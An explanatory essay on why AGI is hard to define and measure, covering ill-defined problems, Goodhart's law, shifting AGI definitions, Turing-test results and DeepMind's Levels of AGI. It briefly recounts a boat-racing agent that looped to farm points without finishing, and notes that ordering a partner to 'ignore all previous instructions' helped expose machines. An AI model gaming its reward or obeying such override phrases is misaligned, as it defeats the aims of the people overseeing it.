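# Why some AI goals are hard to define and evaluate, and how the goalposts for artificial general intelligence have moved

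## What makes a goal well defined or ill defined?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability. Companies raise money to build it, and contracts and policy proposals refer to it, but the people who use the term do not agree on what would show that somebody had built it. This makes AGI an ill-defined goal, meaning one with no agreed test of whether a proposed result meets it. Other AI goals are better defined. In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue played a six-game chess match against Garry Kasparov, and the final score of 3½ to 2½ showed that the machine had won.

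AI researchers have long studied the difference between well-defined and ill-defined goals. Many of the ideas needed to think about AGI existed by 1973, and they came from work on logic, chess, designing houses and composing a fugue.

### A test for proposed solutions

In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (mostly written in 1952 and published in 1956), the computer scientist John McCarthy called a problem well defined if there is a test that confirms a correct solution in a finite number of steps. If the test is a computer program that computes a function *f*, and *r* is the output that means "correct", then solving the problem means finding an input *n* for which *f*(*n*) = *r*. A machine can do this by brute force, trying every *n* a few steps at a time so that it doesn't get stuck on one that never finishes. It will find a solution if one exists. If none exists, it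 may search forever, because McCarthy's definition allows the test to run forever when a proposed solution is wrong.

Marvin Minsky adopted the definition in his 1961 survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He remarked that all such problems are trivial in one sense, since blind search will eventually solve them. But blind search is impractical for a problem like chess, where Minsky estimated that there are about 10^120 paths through a game. A problem can therefore be well defined and still be too hard to solve in practice, because the definition requires only that we would recognize success.

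The same idea appears in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the funding request that gave the field its name. The proposal calls a problem well defined if one can check mechanically whether an answer is valid. But the founders did not try to make their own main goal well defined, and the proposal left "intelligence" undefined, as Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*.

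McCarthy knew that his definition left things out. He wrote that some worthwhile problems have more or less satisfactory answers, but no way to decide in reasonable time whether a given answer can be improved. He also complained that his brute-force methods did not account for partial success, even though knowing that one is close is a great help in any search.

To define partial success, Minsky imagined a device that picks the better of any two attempts. Such a device does not give us a goal, because it doesn't define when to stop. But if its choices are transitive (whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C), we can define progress and ask a machine to do the best it can in the time available. For AGI, the comparisons are not always consistent, so even progress can be hard to define.

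### The fugue, the house and the battleship

Minsky described an ill-defined problem only as one that is not well defined. *On fugues and functionalism* (Bell, 2020) describes how Walter Reitman, a psychologist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, tried to provide a fuller definition. Around 1960, Reitman and the pianist Marta Sánchez tape-recorded a composer thinking aloud while he wrote a fugue, a piece in which several musical lines imitate one theme. The transcript ran to 150 pages. In it, the composer tried out a second melody to go with his theme and dropped it at once because it repeated the theme too closely. Nobody had given him that reason, which arose from a choice he had made earlier.

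The task had one main requirement, that the result be a fugue. Reitman called this an open constraint because the task left it incompletely specified. The composer supplied the other requirements as he worked, a pattern Reitman called constraint proliferation. Reitman had hoped to describe this process with the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon that needs a description of the solution, or a test for it, before it can start. The program did not fit the process, so Reitman and his colleagues built a different model.

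Some years later, Simon (1973) replied in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* that there is no real boundary between well structured and ill structured problems. (In most of this literature, "ill structured" and "ill defined" mean the same thing.) He listed six marks of a well structured problem. First, there is a definite criterion for testing solutions and a mechanical way to apply it. Second, the solver can represent the start, the goal and everything in between. Third, it can represent every move it might consider. Fourth, it can represent any knowledge it might pick up on the way. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the physical world, the solver's picture of that world is completely accurate. Sixth, all of this takes only a practicable amount of computation.

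Simon then found that the standard examples of well structured problems don't meet the definition. "Best move" in chess has an exact meaning in principle, but no machine can compute it, so a program maximizes a rough evaluation of the position instead and may still lose. A logician may prove a theorem using an idea from outside the formal system in which the theorem was posed. In Simon's account, problems start out ill structured and become well structured only as people prepare them for a solver.

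Simon's example of an ill-structured problem is an architect designing a house. At first the architect has no criterion for a good design and no list of the shapes and materials to consider, which for Simon include ice and camel's hides. But the architect divides the job into smaller problems. One is the heating system, which can be tested by whether it holds a certain temperature when it is a given number of degrees below zero outside. At any moment the architect is working on something fairly well structured, although the whole design is not. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship, with some fourteen departments settling the final details.

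People can work towards an ill-defined goal, as they do when they build houses. But in Simon's examples, someone has the authority to accept the result and so close the open constraints, though he does not dwell on this. The house has a client, and the battleship design went to a Board for approval. "Build an AGI" has one open constraint, much like "write a fugue", but many groups close it in different ways, and nobody has the authority to decide among them.

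Researchers who build teaching software for subjects such as law and architecture have added some useful detail. *Considering ill-definedness of problem tasks under the aspect of solution space* grades problems in five steps, from those with a single solution to those where nobody can verify a solution at all. Beating a chess champion belongs on the fourth step, with many possible strategies and a result that anyone can check. The literature survey in Aleven, Ashley and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Intelligent Tutoring Systems for Ill-Defined Domains*, draws attention to open-textured concepts, which are terms like "vehicle" in a statute that have no absolute definition and cause trouble once someone has to apply them to a concrete case. Computer models of law cope in four ways, the survey found: they impose a definition, ask the user for one, reason from earlier cases,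 or ignore the difficulty. ("Ill-defined" is itself open-textured, according to *Concepts, structures, and goals*, a later paper in the same line of work.)

### Four questions to ask of a goal

Four questions summarize this literature. Is there a test for the goal? Are its terms fixed? Can we rank two partial results? Do the criteria stay the same while people work? A goal may do well on some of these and badly on others, so answering them separately is more informative than just calling the goal well defined or ill defined.

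| Goal | Is there a test? | Are its terms fixed? | Can we rank partial results? | Do the criteria stay put? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the world chess champion | Yes: win a match | Nearly | Yes: match scores and ratings | Yes |
| Predict protein structures (CASP) | Yes: compare with a measured structure | Mostly | Yes: a score from 0 to 100 | Within a round; organizers add categories later |
| Build AGI | None that all parties accept | No | Only in part | No |

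Even the goal in the chess row is only nearly well defined. In 1997 chess had two rival world champions, Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov, because of a split in 1993. People could have argued about whether Deep Blue had really beaten *the* champion, but there was very little argument because most people regarded Kasparov as the strongest player alive.

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a contest that has run every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the goal is to predict the shape from the sequence. The organizers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, give out the sequences, and compare the predictions with the measurements. The main score averages the percentages of the chain that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth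 of a metre). There is no natural passing mark, but the organizers came to treat about 90 as comparable with laboratory work. When DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 in 2020, they called the problem largely solved for single protein chains. Later rounds put more emphasis on harder problems, such as complexes of several molecules. The target therefore moved, but it moved openly and after the earlier result had been recorded, and nobody retracted that result.

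CASP is probably the most instructive example, because "understand how proteins fold" sounds about as vague as "build a general intelligence". Its organizers picked one part of the problem, predicting a protein's structure, where they could check predictions against laboratory results that had not yet been published. AGI has no comparable answer to check against.

### The parameters inside a phrase

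A definition of AGI can sound testable while leaving most of the test unspecified. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, identifies at least three hidden parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. A fourth is the weight each task carries in the total.

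Comparing an AI system with humans requires specifying the people, the tasks and the conditions. The average adult cannot read Finnish or write a computer program, so a system that can do either even a little outperforms the average adult at it, but it may be far worse than the average professional translator or programmer. The choice of tasks matters as much. A list drawn from written exams will suit a language model better than one drawn from a week of office work, which includes half-remembered conversations and interrupted errands. The result also depends on whether the people get an hour or a month, whether they have a search engine and a reason to try hard, whether the machine gets one attempt or a thousand, and what software surrounds it.

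When a system is strong at some tasks and weak at others, its overall score depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose System A scores 95 in mathematics and 20 at remembering what happened last week, while System B scores 60 at both. With equal weights, B leads by 60 to 57.5. If mathematics counts double, A leads by 70 to 60. "At cognitive tasks" might also mean at all of them, which is a much stricter rule than any average. A system that beats the average person on 90 tasks out of 100 would fail it.

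Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He applied six approaches to defining AGI, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the approach based on task performance. It did not hold under three others. The economic approach gave no verdict without evidence on whether the systems replace labour, and the sixth rules out yes-or-no verdicts on principle. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the results show that the verdict can depend on the definition even when the evidence stays the same.

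### Vagueness, many dimensions and contested values

AGI is a vague term, but vagueness is the least of the problems with defining it. A vague term has no sharp boundary. For example, there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. People usually deal with this by choosing a cutoff, as the law does with the age of majority. CASP's mark of 90 is such a cutoff, and it works because everybody agrees on the scale.

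With several dimensions there may be no such scale. For example, three systems might rank A, B, C from best to worst on memory, B, C, A on mathematics, and C, A, B on language. If one system counts as better than another when it is ahead on two of the three abilities, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Minsky's condition for "progress" rules out this failure of transitivity, and drawing a sharper line doesn't fix it. Giving each ability a fixed weight would, but somebody has to choose the weights.

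If a new system beats an old one on every ability, people can rank the two without agreeing on how much each ability matters. That is why they can agree that this year's models are well ahead of those from five years ago and still disagree completely about how close either group is to AGI.

Nguyen thinks much of the public argument about machine intelligence comes from this source. Some researchers called GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, an early and incomplete AGI, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI systems were not as smart as a household cat. In Nguyen's view, the researchers meant breadth of performance and LeCun meant reasoning, and the disagreement would be easier to untangle if each facet of intelligence had its own word. Separate words would help only up to a point, because LeCun also said that the systems could not plan or reason well, and new vocabulary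 will not settle a claim about what they can do.

The third difficulty concerns values. The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, describes concepts such as democracy and art, where competent people go on disagreeing about what deserves the name and no further evidence settles the dispute. When people disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera, by contrast, both can assume they mean the same thing by "oils". Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, compares disputes over contested concepts to a championship without a scoreboard, in which every team claims to play the game best.

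Gallie set conditions for the idea, usually counted as seven. The concept must express approval of some achievement. That achievement must be internally complex and open to rival descriptions of which parts matter most. The concept's meaning must be open to revision as circumstances change. Each party must know that others contest its use of the concept. All parties must look back to an exemplar, an original case whose authority they accept. The competition between their uses must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

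Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence", and with it general intelligence, has several of these features: it is a term of praise, it has many parts, new cases change it, and rival parties know that they are rivals. He leaves open whether there is a shared exemplar. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but the parties disagree about what in it is exemplary (what people know, how fast they learn, or the work they do). It is also a strange exemplar for a class of machines that has no undisputed member. Whether AGI meets the condition about competition is doubtful too, since it is hard to say whether thirty years of argument have improved the concept or only produced more versions of it. AGI may not even be a term of praise, because some people use "AGI" mainly to name a danger.

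A partial fit is enough to support Aguilera Briones's practical conclusion that we should not count on better evidence about systems to end the disagreement, but it doesn't show that the disagreement can never end. People might settle on a convention for a limited purpose, such as a contract, while still arguing about the word. Bowker, writing about medical education, holds that the lack of an agreed way to settle such an argument is not a defect and keeps the argument worth having. That may be right for a profession arguing about its ideals, but it is harder to accept when money or legal duties depend on the answer.

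### From the idea to the measurement

Psychologists have worked with undefined central terms for over a century, and their vocabulary for doing so is useful here. A *construct* is the abstract quality that a measurement is meant to capture, such as intelligence. An *operationalization* is a rule that turns the construct into something observable. The famous example in AI is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, which replaces the question of whether a machine can think with the question of whether a judge who exchanges written messages with it can tell it from a person. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for a goal that we cannot measure directly, such as the rough evaluation that Simon's chess program maximizes because it cannot compute the best move.

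*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct it claims to measure. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Deep Blue was such a machine, but it could only play chess. Its match against Kasparov was a close to perfect test of chess but had poor validity as a test of general intelligence, even though the rule for who wins was perfectly clear. Making a goal well defined can therefore replace it with a different goal, in this case replacing general intelligence with winning at chess.

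*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy. A clearer example comes from 2016, when OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for the game's score, which had been a decent proxy for racing well before anyone trained an agent on it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle for ever, hitting the same few targets as they reappeared, and it outscored human players without finishing the race.

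### Does a science need its definition first?

There is a serious reply to all this worry about definitions, which is that sciences often get on without them. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004), a history of the thermometer, gives the best-documented case. Early instrument makers did not know what temperature was, and they had no agreed fixed points to mark on their scales. Proposals included the heat of the human body, melting butter, and the air in a deep cellar. Boiling water seemed better, until careful experimenters found that it boils at different temperatures depending on the vessel and the air dissolved in it. (The steam above it turned out to be steadier.)

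Testing thermometers was circular, because checking that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter requires a thermometer that one already trusts. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault got round this by requiring only that thermometers of one type agree with each other, without trying to prove that any of them was true. Mercury thermometers made of different glass diverged at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better, so he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supplied a theoretical definition of temperature from 1848 onwards, after people had been using thermometers for two centuries. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each standard starts from the one before and then helps to correct it.

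AI researchers can make a similar claim. As Nguyen says, the field has produced remarkable systems without settling its basic concepts. On this view, researchers should build imperfect tests, see where they fail, and let the definition emerge later.

How well the comparison between thermometers and tests of AI holds depends on whether the tests agree with one another. Thermometers made of quite different materials ranked most things in the same order from hot to cold, and their disagreements were small enough to investigate, as one would expect if they all measured a single quantity. Aguilera Briones argues that the leading attempts to measure AGI measure different quantities. Nguyen likewise doubts that "intelligence" will come to work as "mass" and "charge" do in physics, because each new system leads people to revise what the word means. Neither has shown that tests of AI cannot converge,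 which is partly an empirical question, and the tests might agree more than either expects.

Two differences would remain even then. First, Regnault could take years over his air thermometers because no contract or safety rule took effect at a particular temperature, whereas people already want to base decisions on whether AGI has been reached. Second, a test of AI may become less valid through use, because developers can train a system on the kind of task it contains. Thermometers don't have this problem, since measuring the boiling point of water doesn't change it.

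## How has the meaning of AGI changed, and have the goalposts moved?

People who disagree about AGI accuse each other of moving the goalposts. Some say sceptics demand more whenever a machine meets their standard, while others say companies weaken the standard so they can claim to have met it. Both accusations are about changes over time, so it helps to start with what people wrote about the goal and when they wrote it.

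### The wording from 1950 to 2007

Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 was the first well-known test for something like AGI, though he never used the term. He wanted to separate the "intellectual capacities of a man" from the physical ones, and he thought that written questions could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His standard therefore required both human-level ability and breadth. It excluded physical abilities and how the machine arrives at its answers.

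The term AGI dates from a 1997 paper about weapons, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud feared an arms race between states with self-replicating factories, and he needed a name for software that could run the factories and the armies without people. By AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or have any ability the job didn't require. Gubrud's criterion was therefore whether a machine could replace a person at work, rather than whether it could pass for a person, as Turing had required.

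*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes a second, independent origin of the term. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" as the title of a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. Legg didn't know of Gubrud's paper. The book, edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2007. Its criteria for AGI are that a system has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve a variety of complex problems, and can learn to solve new ones that it had no information about when it was built.

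This definition adds learning and self-understanding, and drops the comparison with humans. A system with the abilities of a bright ten-year-old might meet it, though nobody could use that system to plan a battle. So by 2007 the term already had two meanings, and a machine could count as AGI under one but not the other.

### From work to psychology to superintelligence

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition again focused on replacing workers, as Gubrud's had, and left out learning and self-understanding. It is stricter than Gubrud's in requiring systems to "outperform" humans rather than "rival" them, but looser in saying "most" rather than "essentially any".

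From 2023, beginning with Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, several groups drew on psychology to define AGI through lists of human abilities. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, now use ten cognitive faculties. When they quote Gubrud's definition, they omit the words "industrial or military", which makes a phrase about factories and wars read like one about cognition in general. The psychological definitions add an explicit human baseline but drop the criterion that someone could put the system to work.

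Some companies have begun to name a goal beyond AGI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, named his new company Safe Superintelligence in 2024. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in July 2025 that superintelligence was coming sooner rather than later, and Axios, in *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025), gave the definition as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way".

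Meta's annual report of January 2026 defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence and warns that its arrival is hard to predict, according to Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*. Of the 515 large US-listed companies Caporal examined, 437 mentioned AI in their 2026 annual reports, but only Meta mentioned AGI or superintelligence. The change in vocabulary still appears mostly in speeches, company names and press releases.

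The words "in every way" remove the need to decide how much each ability counts, and they make the claim easy to refute, because one remaining human advantage is enough. Without them, "surpasses human intelligence" again leaves open which humans and which tasks are meant.

### The AI effect

The best-known complaint about moving goalposts is older than the term AGI. Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Pamela McCorduck wrote in her 1979 history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. People now call this the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once machines can do it.

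Days after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) that many people were "rushing to assure us" that the machine was not intelligent. He had been surprised himself, because a year earlier he had told his students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans.

We can't tell from this pattern whether the critics were being unfair, because at least three different changes can look like moving the goalposts. People may *drop a proxy* because a machine met it without having the ability it stood for. They may *raise the bar*, demanding more because a machine has met the old demand. Or they may *lower the bar*, accepting less so that an existing or expected system will qualify. People who drop a proxy have often just learned that the test didn't measure the ability. To distinguish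 this from raising the bar, one can ask whether the critics can name something that a system with the ability should be able to do but this one can't, and whether they made the objection before the machine succeeded.

### Chess as a failed proxy

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Any programs that could would be "programs of general intelligence", as moody as people, and might say that they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Hofstadter was well aware of the AI effect, since the same book made Tesler's remark famous, but he thought that playing chess that well required general intelligence.

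In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Kasparov, but Kasparov won the match 4 to 2. Days later, The Spokesman-Review printed Hofstadter's reaction: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, and that the machine had only found a way around deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping wings. Hofstadter gave up on chess as a test of thought fifteen months before Deep Blue won a match.

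After Deep Blue, it made sense to stop treating chess as evidence of general intelligence. This may look like the AI effect, but there was good independent evidence that chess had failed as a proxy. Hofstadter had expected a champion-level chess program to have general intelligence. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who went back to Hofstadter's book after the 1996 match, called that prediction thoroughly disproved. In his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis pointed out that Deep Blue could only produce very good moves. It lacked even a general understanding of chess, and could not answer what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

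Davis's defence of the deeper point is less convincing. He argued that the match had shown Hofstadter to be "profoundly right", because Kasparov won by stepping back from the game to find the machine's weaknesses. He also wrote that the essential point would remain even if a later program overcame this advantage, as one did the next year. But if a defeat for Kasparov would not have counted against the claim, the match did not test it.

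Some people drew the opposite conclusion from the same games. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov described a pawn sacrifice that he had believed no computer would make, and called it his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. McDermott reused the image of flight to argue that Deep Blue does think about chess, writing that to deny this is like denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. He and Hofstadter essentially agreed about what the machine did, but disagreed about whether "thinking" names a result or a way of getting there. A win at chess could not on its own explain how human intelligence works. In a later profile by James Somers, excerpted in The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013), Hofstadter said that this was the question that interested him, and that few others in the field still cared about it.

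### The Turing test

The Turing test was the field's most famous standard, whereas chess was a proxy that one thinker proposed in passing. The psychologists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have done the most careful work on whether language models pass the test. They began with a simplified version in which a judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), it passed in 54%, compared with 67% for real people.

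Jones and Bergen then ran the three-party version, which most readers of Turing regard as the original. They released the results in 2025 and published them with a further experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine simultaneously on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. This version is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a human and knows that exactly one is human. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games after exclusions.

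| Machine | Instructions | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Play a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Play a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Convince the interrogator that you are human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Convince the interrogator that you are human | 36% |
| ELIZA (a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s) | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Convince the interrogator that you are human | 21% |

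The persona was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A machine indistinguishable from a person should score about 50%, and both models with the persona reached that level overall. A score of 50% could also mean that the interrogators were guessing at random, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check. The interrogators usually identified it as a machine, so they were paying some attention.

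The result for GPT-4.5 is solid, but the result for Llama is weaker than the headline figure suggests, because Llama won only 45% of 108 games among the undergraduates. With so few games, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%. At 36%, the students would correctly identify the human in nearly two out of three games.

To address the objection that five minutes is too short, Jones and Bergen ran a second experiment in which 205 people played 396 games lasting fifteen minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. Llama won 56% and ELIZA 17%.

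Another objection is that the machines won through superficial tricks of style, and the evidence for this is mixed. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most effective tactics were strange ones, such as using nonsense words or ordering the other party to ignore all previous instructions, but few people tried them. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen reply that style alone cannot explain a win, since the machine has to seem more human than an actual person does. But a score of 73% is odd for a test of whether two things are indistinguishable, because an interrogator who chose whichever partner seemed *less* human would have been right 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 matched people's expectations of a human better than the humans did, which is different from being like a human.

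Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence. In a UC San Diego press release about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that seeing machines pass the test "forces us to rethink what it measures". He explained that the models had won by making mistakes as a person would, which is not really the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind.

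Many critics rejected the Turing test long before any machine passed it, so they neither dropped it as a proxy nor raised the bar afterward. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a machine could give all the right answers without understanding any of them. Others had asked for a stricter version in advance. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass by 2029, and their rules give each judge two hours with each candidate. People who ask for a longer test today are therefore repeating an earlier demand. Only those who once accepted a short conversation as enough, and changed their minds when a machine managed it, can be accused of moving the goalposts.

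### Raising and lowering the bar

The pass mark for the Turing test is a small, clear example of moving goalposts, because it rose after a machine had met the old one. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He didn't call this a pass mark, but others did. In 2014 the organizers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed, because it had fooled 33% of the judges. Few AI researchers accepted this, and Jones and Bergen require 50%. The higher mark is easy to defend, since ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, won 27% of its games against the people recruited online, and a standard that such an old program nearly meets is too low.

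Some later definitions of AGI add requirements that the 2007 definition did not include. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human abilities in every relevant domain. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reserves the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on difficult projects that take months. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains that many people who now talk about AGI really mean superintelligence. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

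These texts show that some definitions require more than older ones did, but not that anyone changed a definition *because* a machine had met it. An older argument also links AGI with superhuman ability. In 1997, Gubrud pointed out that a machine that reasons as well as a person also never gets tired, calculates instantly and can be copied without twenty years of schooling, so matching human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it.

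The psychologist Gary Marcus argues that people have lowered the standard for AGI. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, written around the start of 2025, he objects to economic definitions, especially the reported proposal by Microsoft and OpenAI to define AGI by $100 billion in profits. By that measure, he says, the iPhone achieved AGI long ago. The proposal is his strongest example because it defines AGI without referring to what the system can do.

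Marcus's complaint about OpenAI's Charter is weaker. He presents its economic wording as a retreat from the cognitive criteria generally used in the field, and cites OpenAI's phrase of February 2023, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", as an example of the older view. But the Charter came five years before that phrase, and two decades before the Charter, Gubrud had already defined AGI by the work it could take over. Marcus also accuses Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of fitting the definition to existing systems when they announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Yet the 2007 definition doesn't require human-level performance either, so they could answer that Marcus is asking for more than it did.

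### Has the meaning been stable?

Marcus says that the meaning of AGI has been "reasonably clear" for a long time and that his own goalposts have not moved. In May 2023 he defined AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general" and at least about as resourceful and reliable as a human's, and Goertzel and Legg both approved the wording. He and Davis also published concrete tests around that time, such as following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check.

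Publishing tests in advance is the right way to guard against moving them. But the approval of Goertzel and Legg proves less than Marcus suggests, because Goertzel endorsed both the 2007 definition and the 2023 wording, which differ. The 2023 wording adds human-level reliability and leaves out self-understanding, which the 2007 definition required. The idea of one system that can handle many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones, has lasted since 1997, but how well the system must do so, and compared with whom, has changed repeatedly.

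Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) presents the opposite view. Its author, Deni Ellis Béchard, reports a friend's claim that most people in 1995, if they could see today's AI, would call its intelligence humanlike or even superhuman. The claim can't be tested, but it is plausible as a guess about first impressions. However, ELIZA's record shows that first impressions of machines are unreliable, and people in 1995 might have revised theirs after a month of daily use.

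The claim also concerns a different question from Marcus's. An observer from the 1990s could be astonished by a system that converses fluently about science, call it intelligent, and still deny that it was AGI in Gubrud's sense because it couldn't run a mine. So it may be true both that people have become harder to impress, as Béchard's friend says, and that the core idea of AGI has lasted, as Marcus says.

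Béchard suggests that the concept of AGI itself emerged from this habit of raising the standard. The early texts don't support that very well. Gubrud was thinking about arms races, and Musser describes the researchers around Goertzel as a small group who wanted the field to pursue ambitious goals again after the disappointments of the 1990s. Those researchers were returning to an ambition that Turing and the founders of AI already had.

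### Why disagreement can grow as the target gets closer

Disputes over the word "AGI" have grown louder as AI systems have improved. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in June 2026 that this is no evidence that the term never meant anything. If a destination is vague, he pointed out, we should expect more disagreement about whether we have arrived as we get closer to it.

Suppose three people measure general ability on the same scale from 0 to 100 but set the threshold for AGI at 60, 75 and 90. When the best system scores 20, all three say that it isn't AGI, and they may not even notice that their definitions differ. When it scores 80, two say that it is AGI and one says that it isn't. They disagree because the score falls between their thresholds, not because anyone has moved the goalposts. At 95, all three would agree that the system is AGI.

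The same thing happens with ordinary vague words. Travellers leaving London for "the north of England" agree on which way to go, but somewhere around Derbyshire they start to argue about whether they have arrived. Their disagreement about where the north begins doesn't show that the north doesn't exist.

This is a good reply to the claim that disagreement over the term AGI proves it is empty, but it doesn't prove that AGI is a useful concept. The example assumes a single scale. If the definitions measure different things, as Aguilera Briones maintains, a system might satisfy an economic definition and remain far from satisfying one based on learning. There would then be several destinations instead of one with a blurred edge. With one vague destination, the disagreement should shrink again as systems pass even the strictest definitions, but with several, it could last as long as systems keep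 improving faster in some directions than in others.

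## Can AGI be measured as a profile of human abilities?

If general intelligence has many parts, we could try to measure AGI by listing the parts, testing each one, and comparing the results with people's. This gives a profile, which for current AI systems is usually *jagged*, meaning far above human level on some abilities and below it on others. We then have to decide which profiles count as AGI, and the proposals made since 2023 differ considerably in how they do this.

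### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced in *Position* (2023), is a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
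| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | People doing small tasks through a website |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
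| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

From level 2 upwards, a system is compared only with adults who already have the skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system's overall level is the one it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still at the Emerging level in mathematics, factual accuracy and most other tasks. They therefore rated the chatbots as Emerging AGI.

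Morris and colleagues do not require AGI to perform physical tasks or be conscious. A system that could do the work qualifies even if nobody has deployed it. But they do treat some abilities as prerequisites for generality, including learning new skills and asking for help when needed.

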